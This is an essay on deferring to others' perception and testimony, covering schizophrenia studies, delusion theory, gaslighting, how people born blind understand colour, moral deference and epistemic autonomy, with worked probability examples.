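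*Integration of Sensory and Social Information during Decision Making in Schizophrenia* (Simonsen, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 35 patients with schizophrenia and 40 comparison participants guessed whether the next marble from a hidden urn would be red or green. They could use their own sample of eight marbles and the choices of four other people, who also indicated whether their confidence was high or low. The patients gave more weight to their own marbles and less to the other people's choices than the comparison participants did. This difference was larger in patients with more severe symptoms.

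The patients also seemed to count their own evidence more than once. Suppose a woman's sample makes red four times as likely as green, so she should be 80% confident in red. If she counts the sample twice, the odds become 16:1 and her confidence rises to 94%, though she has seen nothing new. Simonsen and colleagues inferred the double counting from a statistical model that fitted people's guesses better than three simpler ones, rather than observing it directly.

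The results may conflict because the participants had different kinds of evidence of their own. In the experiment on dates, they had only a hazy memory, but in the one on marbles, they had just looked at the sample. People might hold on to what they have just seen but readily give up what they only half remember. That tendency would be a problem for people who hear voices, because the voices seem to them like something they have just heard.

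The order in which people receive information may also matter. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* (Scheunemann, Fischer and Moritz, 2021), about 1,400 people online guessed the ages of five people in photographs, then saw several made-up guesses attributed to others, one at a time. The 80 participants who reported the most psychotic-like experiences moved further towards each new guess than the 1,107 who reported few, especially when it was far from the previous guesses. If the latest information influences such people unusually strongly, the patients in the experiment on dates may have followed the advice mainly because it came after their own answers, rather than because they had much trust in the adviser. This is only a possibility, because most people in the online experiment weren't patients.

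*Differential Impact of Social and Non-social Cues on Decision-making* (Griffin, Vasilichi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters that information comes from people. Participants chose repeatedly between a blue option and a green one, and a red frame around one of them served as a hint. The researchers told participants in one session that the frame showed what earlier players had chosen, and in the other that it came from a computerised roulette wheel whose hints might be mostly good or mostly bad at any given time. Participants could learn how useful the frame was by seeing which choices were rewarded.

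Overall, 14 people who had recently had a first episode of psychosis were the most inclined to follow the hint, followed by 12 people at risk of psychosis and then 14 healthy participants. The healthy participants leaned towards the hint more when they thought it came from people, and the first-episode group did so more when they thought it came from the wheel. The supposed source made no difference for the at-risk group.

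Unlike the other two groups, the healthy participants were worse at telling good hints from bad ones when they thought the hints came from people. So their greater readiness to follow people was partly a mistake, and the patients' indifference to the source was in one way more reasonable. Griffin and colleagues conclude that psychosis doesn't involve a simple and specific problem with social information. However, the study had so few participants that the details could easily change in a larger one. The groups also didn't differ in how often they chose the framed option. The differences appeared only after the researchers used a statistical model to separate the pull of the hint from what people had learned about its value.

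### The testimonial theory of delusion

Most theories of delusion focus on what happens inside one person, such as strange experiences or faulty reasoning. Miyazono and Salice (2020), in *Social epistemological conception of delusion*, argue that people's dealings with others also help to cause delusions. They think that people with schizophrenia tend to have fewer conversations in which others tell them things (*testimonial isolation*) and to give too little weight to what others do tell them (*testimonial discount*), and that both tendencies contribute to their delusions.

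One example is a man of 33 who firmly believed that he had no internal organs. His doctors told him this was impossible, and he admitted that he couldn't quite understand it himself, but he couldn't shake the belief. He also believed that spirit doctors had removed the organs by magic one night, that God was punishing him for a sin, and that heaven would reject him because he was no longer a proper human being.

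Miyazono and Salice find two things puzzling about such cases. The first is that the man seems to have changed his mind in response to strange feelings in his body, yet he wouldn't change it back in response to his doctors. Both reactions make sense if he gives too little weight to other people's word in particular. A stubborn attachment to his existing beliefs can't explain them, because before the feelings began he believed he had organs. The second puzzle is why one odd belief grew into a whole story. Isolation might explain that, since a man who seldom talks to anyone will hear few objections as he adds to the story.

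Strange experiences don't have to lead to delusions. Kaliuzhna and colleagues point out that people who have lost a limb may still feel it but don't believe it is there. But they can see that it is gone, whereas the man with the strange feelings couldn't look inside himself. He depended on his doctors, as a colour-blind person depends on others to tell red from green, so discounting what the doctors said would do him more harm.

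Discounting other people's denials could leave the voice hearer from the earlier example much too confident that the voice was real. If she weighs the denials properly, she will be 33% confident after one and 5% confident after two. Suppose she gives each denial only 46% of its proper weight, like the people in Chennai who discounted their partner's draws by 54%. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.105 to the power of 0.46, or about 0.36, and she will still be 63% confident after one denial and 37% after two. If she also counts her own experience twice, as Simonsen's patients seemed to do with their marbles, she will be 89% confident after one denial and 74% after two, and it will take four to bring her below 50%. If she lives alone and nobody contradicts her, she will stay at 83% even if she reasons perfectly.

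The experiments give this theory mixed support. The patients who gave too little weight to other people's choices about marbles behaved as it predicts, and those with worse symptoms gave them even less weight. But Miyazono and Salice describe testimonial discount as a *general* tendency in schizophrenia, which is hard to reconcile with the patients who revised their dates more than the comparison group did. A narrower version might survive, in which people discount what others say only when it conflicts with something they feel or perceive themselves. The man without organs would fit both versions equally well.

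It is also unclear whether distrust leads to delusions or results from them. Someone who believes that her neighbours are plotting against her has what seems to her a good reason to avoid them and disbelieve what they say. Worse symptoms would then go with less trust in other people even if distrust had not helped cause the delusion. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow people from before their delusions began, but the experiments on dates and marbles tested patients who were already ill.

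None of these experiments tested isolation, because in every one the researchers supplied the other people's answers. A patient who readily takes advice that a psychologist gives him in a booklet may go home to a flat where nobody visits. Even if he would believe someone who told him that the hall is empty, he would have no one there to tell him.

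## What deferring costs in agency and understanding

A woman who relies on her family to tell her what they see and hear has less control over what she believes and does, even if they are always at home to tell her. She may hold beliefs that she can't explain or use, and some may hardly seem her own. She may also start to doubt things she perceives perfectly well, and if she then stops telling people what she perceives, they lose what she could have told them.

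### Depending on a reporter

The gardener who judges tomatoes correctly 70% of the time gains a lot by asking her neighbour, who is right 90% of the time. But suppose he is away on half the days she picks them. If she uses her own eyes on those days, she will be right 80% of the time overall. If she has relied on him so much that she no longer looks closely and can only guess when he is away, she will be right 70% of the time overall, no better than before she met him.

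The 2022 essay *Dangers of deference* suggests why she might stop looking. If you are going to defer anyway, new information makes little difference to you, so you look for less of it. The essay offers no experiments to support this, but it seems plausible. Someone who has followed a friend around a foreign city, for example, may struggle to find the hotel alone because they paid little attention to the route.

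A reporter may also be present but hard to ask. The man who went home without a washbag had a helpful shop assistant nearby but didn't like to trouble her again.

A person who relies on someone else's reports may not notice when those reports start being wrong. Suppose the gardener writes down her own impression of each tomato before her neighbour gives his. The table shows how often they would disagree, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. The last column is for someone who can only guess.

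| How often the neighbour is right | Disagreements if she is right 70% of the time | Disagreements if she is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% (he has lost his glasses) | 50% | 50% |
| 10% (he is lying) | 66% | 50% |

If the neighbour starts lying so that he can have the best tomatoes, they will disagree about 20 tomatoes in 30 instead of 10, and she will probably become suspicious. The man who can't tell pink meat from brown gets no such warning, because his guesses will differ from his wife's reports half the time whether she is careful, careless or lying. So the people with the best reason to defer are the least able to tell when the person they defer to is careless or lying.

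### Gaslighting and honest correction

Some people exploit this kind of dependence. The word *gaslighting* comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and the 1944 film. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) retells the film's plot. Gregory has murdered Paula's aunt and wants the jewels he believes are in her attic, so he marries Paula and persuades her to live in the house. When he says he is going out on business, he goes up to the attic and lights the gas there, which dims the lamps in the rest of the house. Paula notices the dimming and hears footsteps overhead, but he tells her she is imagining things. He also makes objects go missing so that she seems to have taken them. Because she can't remember taking them, she starts to think she is going mad.

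Paula's senses are fine, but Gregory changes what she believes about them, which makes his denials far more persuasive. As with the voice hearer, the more false alarms she thinks she has, the less it takes to change her mind. If he convinces her that she has them constantly, he can talk her out of believing almost anything she sees. He does this by faking her track record, which a careful person would use to decide how far to trust herself.

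Abramson, in *On Gaslighting*, argues that a gaslighter aims to make his target feel unable to perceive, reason or react properly, and to make her actually unable to do so. In an earlier paper that Spear quotes, Abramson wrote that the gaslighter undermines her until "she has nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". Abramson thinks the gaslighter does this mainly through manipulation, such as hinting that he will leave her, and that evidence plays little part.

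Spear replies that Gregory gives Paula plenty of evidence, even though he made it up. Even a gaslighter who only bullies his victim needs her to believe that he sees things better than she does. If she stopped believing this, he might still frighten her into obeying, but he couldn't change her opinion of herself. If Spear is right, gaslighting is a particular danger for people who defer, because it relies on the same trust that deferring does.

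An honest correction can use exactly the same words. Either a kind husband or Gregory might say, "Nobody is there. You imagined it." On Abramson's view, what distinguishes them is what the speaker is trying to do. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, gives a definition that doesn't require a bad motive. As *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* sets it out, a man gaslights a woman when four things are true:

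1. He intentionally tells her something.
2. She knows, and he could know, that if it is true she has good reason to think she lacks some basic ability, such as the ability to hear properly.
3. He doesn't actually know that it is true, or that she lacks the ability.
4. She gives his word significant weight.

A husband who has looked in the hall and correctly reports that it is empty isn't gaslighting his wife. Suppose another husband has no reason to doubt his wife's hearing but wants to finish his newspaper, so he stays in his armchair and tells her she is imagining things. If she takes him seriously, he is gaslighting her by Kirk-Giannini's definition but not by Abramson's.

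*Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* objects that the definition is too narrow. It gives the example of a woman who tells her colleagues that they ignore her because of her sex. They know she is right, but they tell her that women can't follow the advanced statistics she is relying on. This looks like gaslighting, although understanding advanced statistics is hardly a basic ability. The paper suggests counting any ability and dropping the third condition. But then a doctor who correctly told a patient that she had early Alzheimer's disease would be gaslighting her. Someone deciding whether to defer needs above all to find out whether the speaker knows what he is talking about, so the third condition seems worth keeping.

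These definitions wouldn't help Paula much, because she can't see what Gregory wants or knows, only how much he asks her to doubt. Spear thinks a patient has good reason to distrust herself if qualified doctors diagnose Alzheimer's and friends she trusts can point to particular things she has forgotten. Even then, she should distrust herself only as far as the evidence of her impairment supports.

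Spear also proposes that a person should give up trust in her faculties *as a whole* only because of evidence, never to save a relationship or avoid a quarrel. Without some trust in her own judgement, she couldn't work out whether the relationship was worth saving. The rule still allows her to defer in a limited area to someone with better eyesight, which Spear considers harmless.

Paula can also check what Gregory says and see how he reacts. The lamps dim while he is supposedly out. If she wrote down when they dimmed and when he left, she would find a pattern that bad eyesight couldn't easily explain, since her eyes wouldn't get worse each time he went out. A husband who was sincerely worried about her would want to see those notes. If Gregory burned them, she would have a reason to distrust him.

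### What a borrowed belief leaves out

*Dangers of deference* also argues that people who borrow a belief don't get the detail that led someone else to it. Without that detail, they can't use the belief well to decide what to do, and don't know how to change it when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the man frying burgers asks his wife to look at one. She says, "It isn't done," and goes to answer the door. He believes her, but doesn't know whether it needs one more minute or five. She could have watched the colour change, but he has only her report, which is soon out of date. Then he remembers that he put beetroot in the mixture. If he knows that she was going by the pink in the middle, he will realise that the beetroot might explain it and fetch a thermometer. Otherwise, the beetroot will seem irrelevant and he will probably overcook the burger.

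He could have avoided most of this by asking her what she saw. If she had said, "There's a pink patch in the middle, about the size of a coin," he would have depended on her eyes just as much, but he could have done more with what she told him.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who are blind from birth show how much someone can learn about colour from others. They don't strictly defer, because they have no colour experience to set aside, but almost everything they know about colour comes from what sighted people say and write. According to an idea that goes back to John Locke, they can therefore learn that marigolds are yellow but can't really understand colour.

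*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to name a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and were less sure about two books.

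The researchers then asked participants to imagine an island full of unfamiliar things, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Both groups made similar guesses about whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour, and gave similar explanations of why things have their colours. About a third of each group explained the colours of natural things by a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green.

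Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. The blind participants had learned from other people and could still reason about objects nobody had ever described to them. They don't seem to have done this by collecting other people's verdicts, so their success may not refute *Dangers of deference*.

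The best evidence for this is *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), in which 20 blind and 20 sighted people sorted 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind participants did worst on colour, although sighted people find an animal's colour much easier to put into words than its shape. If blind people had simply remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average blind person's sorting by colour agreed with the sighted group's at 0.12, against 0.53 for the average sighted person. For shape, the figures were 0.46 and 0.60. Blind participants could guess that a crow is shaped like a pigeon because both are birds. But sighted people put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, which nobody could guess from what kind of animals they are or where they live.

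Blind people reason about manufactured things too. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), 19 blind people and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours various objects would have. Both groups estimated more colours for a fairy tale book than for an instruction manual. One sighted person explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that these books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

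But good reasoning can't replace a missing fact. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions that a blind person might say polar bears are black because black absorbs heat and would keep them warm. The reasoning is sensible but the conclusion is wrong, and one report from a sighted person would correct it. People can also know a fact without using it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind people paid less attention to colour than sighted people when judging how similar two objects were, even if they knew the objects' colours.

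*Dangers of deference* is therefore right about verdicts given without an explanation, but people can accept explanations from others too. If a neighbour tells a colour-blind man which of a hundred tomatoes are ripe, he learns only about those tomatoes. If the neighbour also mentions that tomatoes soften as they redden, he can judge the next one by touch.

### Moral deference

A belief taken from someone else may be true and useful yet not seem like one's own. Philosophers have discussed this worry mostly in ethics. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explain a puzzle from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a friend who is good at geography told him so, and nobody finds this strange. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, told him so. This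 does seem strange, even though some people may know more about ethics than others, just as some know more about geography.

Alison Hills thinks adults have strong reasons not to defer about morality, because deferring would leave them without an understanding of *why* an action is right or wrong. David Enoch thinks that if someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer means taking an unnecessary risk of wronging people. He gives the example that when fighting breaks out in the Middle East, he gets swept up in the mood of his fellow Israelis and regrets it weeks later, while his colleague Alon stays critical from the start. Enoch therefore thinks he should rely on Alon's judgement if he has to vote during a conflict.

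Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, takes a middle position. People should sometimes defer about morality, especially when the stakes are high and they must act soon, but they should normally think for themselves. He adds that it is worse to keep a moral belief on someone's word than to form it that way. Suppose you tell a friend that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and she believes it only because you said so. She can think about it later, but if she still has no other reason after 20 years, something has gone wrong. Nobody would mind, though, if your word were still the only reason for her belief about how far the foxes roam.

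Knutzen gives four reasons why morality is special, and most of them don't apply to a man who relies on his wife to tell him whether a burger is still pink. The first is that people should be able to justify their moral choices to each other. "Sam says it's all right" is a disappointing defence of eating meat, but the man can justify putting a burger back in the pan by saying that his wife told him it was pink. The second is that everyone should be able to see the point of moral rules, because the rules bind everyone and people blame those who break them, whereas nobody needs similar insight into the colour of a burger.

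Knutzen also thinks that people who defer too much about morality become worse at moral reasoning. This applies less to the man with the burger, who can't learn to see pink by practising, though by deferring he may miss the chance to learn what a cooked burger feels like. Finally, Knutzen argues that a society is better at correcting its moral mistakes if many people think independently. That reason does apply to perception, because a group can miss a gas leak if everyone relies on one person's sense of smell.

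McGrath limits the puzzle about John to "pure" deference, which excludes cases where one person's faculties work better than the other's, so the puzzle doesn't cover cases like the burger. Davia and Palmira think John's behaviour seems strange because he is deferring to an equal. A colour-blind man isn't his wife's equal at telling pink from brown, so he has no reason to be embarrassed about deferring to her.

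However, Davia and Palmira also suggest that deferring is more suspicious the closer a subject is to someone's sense of who she is. This could matter to the spiritualists in the experiment on false alarms, if hearing voices is an important part of their lives. A bystander can tell a spiritualist that nobody in the room spoke, and she can believe him without giving up anything she values. If he adds that the voice has no place in a sensible life, he is no longer reporting what he heard. Whether it does is more like the question of whom to marry, which Knutzen thinks people should normally settle for themselves.

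### Being told that an experience isn't real

In *You Don't Exist, Duncan*, Sabien remembers playing with his father and brother when he was seven. His father dug his knuckles into Sabien's scalp, and it burned. Sabien shouted "Ow!" and his father said, "That didn't hurt." His father could have looked at his head and reported that there was no cut, but he couldn't observe the pain.

Sabien describes many milder remarks of this kind. People told him "no one does that" about things he had just done, and that everyone had urges he had never felt. He writes that he has heard such things almost every day of his life and usually says nothing.

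In a comment on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he doesn't feel this sort of thing the way Sabien does, because he is convinced that the rest of the world is wrong. He advised Sabien never to lose track of whose problem it was. Sabien answered that he had very little trouble with that on a conscious level, but that it hurt anyway, perhaps because he was lonely for people like himself. This is one man's account, and the people he describes were mostly assuming that everyone was like them. But his account shows that someone can remain sure of his own experience and still stop telling people about it.

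Yudkowsky's advice would be risky for someone who does misperceive things. If a woman often smells burning when nothing is on fire, and decides that everyone else is wrong, she will never learn to correct for her mistake. The philosopher Robert Pasnau, whom Spear discusses, argues that trusting yourself is valuable for its own sake, so you may sometimes favour your own view even against an equally good judge. That may be a reason to regret losing trust in yourself, but it isn't evidence that your perception is correct.

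The woman can still partly trust herself. She did smell burning, and her eyes, memory and judgement are as good as they were before. Her family can help by saying "I can't smell anything", which describes their perception without denying hers, rather than "You're imagining things again", which may lead her to doubt much more than her sense of smell.

Sometimes the family should defer to her. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams argue that someone who lacks an experience normally has a duty to believe members of marginalised groups about it. In their main example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that an all-gender toilet sign with a mermaid or an alien on it is harmful. Pearlman and Williams think the owner should normally believe this, and may have a duty to take down the sign even if he doesn't believe it.

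Part of their argument is that the speaker has information the listener lacks. This also applies to a woman with hyperacusis who says the vacuum cleaner is unbearable. Her husband can measure how loud it is, but she knows better than he does whether she can stand it. Even if he doubts her, he can turn it off, just as Sabien's father could have stopped when his son shouted.

### When the unusual perceiver goes quiet

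A group can lose a great deal when one person stops speaking up. Suppose ten people share an office. One woman would notice a faint gas leak 80% of the time, while each of the others would notice it 2% of the time. If their chances of noticing are independent, there is an 83% chance that somebody will report a leak. If she has stopped speaking up because her colleagues kept laughing at her, the chance falls to 17%.

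She sometimes smells gas when there isn't any. If this happens on 5% of working days, she will raise about 12 false alarms a year, and checking each one with a meter for five minutes will take about an hour a year in total. In an office that had no meter and had to evacuate the building every time, people might reasonably find the false alarms harder to accept.

Even someone whose perception is simply worse than other people's can have something useful to report. Suppose a firm marks its safe valves green and its dangerous ones red. A colour-blind engineer who keeps quiet and asks a friend each time will probably manage. But if he tells his employers that he can't see the difference, they can add labels, which will also help the next colour-blind engineer and anyone looking for a valve in bad light.

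Deferring doesn't require this silence. A woman can say, "I smell gas, but I believe you that there isn't any," which tells her colleagues what she perceives as well as what she concludes. If she says only that there is no gas, they may count her as another person who smelled nothing, and a cascade can start. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) makes a similar suggestion about opinions in general. People can't avoid deferring about most subjects, but they can say when they are doing it and to whom. A listener who hears "I think so because Alice does" can then question Alice instead of assuming that everyone reached the same view independently.

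### A cook who asks about meat but not about seasoning

Philosophers use the term *epistemic autonomy* for being in charge of one's own beliefs. Everyone has to rely on other people for some beliefs, so on a reasonable view, an autonomous person decides whom to rely on, for what, and when to stop. On this view, deferring can be an exercise of autonomy.

Take a colour-blind cook who can't tell by looking whether a steak is still pink. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* lists red and brown among the colours that people like him confuse. Suppose he is right about the steaks half the time and about the sauce's seasoning 90% of the time. The cook beside him is right about the steaks 90% of the time and about the seasoning 80% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that mistakes about the steaks are unrelated to mistakes about the sauce.

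| What he asks her about | Steaks right | Sauces right | Plates with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Steak and sauce | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Steak only | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A cook who can't see pink does best to defer about steaks to someone who can, and to trust his own tongue. If she tells him the sauce needs salt, he can taste it again and weigh her opinion with his own. But her excellent record with steaks isn't evidence that she tastes salt better than he does. If she told him that not seeing pink meant he shouldn't trust himself about anything in a kitchen, he would have good reason to be wary of her.

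He can also check her reports with the kitchen thermometer, even though he can't see the colour himself. He is too busy to test every steak, but he can test 20 over a week and compare the results with what she said. Suppose he decides in advance to stop relying on her if she is wrong about five or more. If she is still right 90% of the time, he has a 4% chance of dropping her by mistake. If she has become careless and is right only half the time, he has a 99% chance of finding out.

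The cook can test his colleague and still defer to her on nearly every steak. Pearlman and Williams adopt an account of trust on which a person who defers considers the matter settled and doesn't look for more opinions, although new information can still change their mind. When the colleague says a steak is still pink, the cook believes her and puts it back on the grill. He tests her to decide whether to go on believing her next week.

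He can do all this because he has a thermometer, other colleagues he could ask, and a job he won't lose if he stops asking her. Suppose a blind man relies on one carer for his post, his meals and most of his company. Even if he discovers she lied to him about one letter, he may have to keep believing her about the next. A second visitor who reads him a few of the same letters could help his autonomy more than any advice to think for himself.
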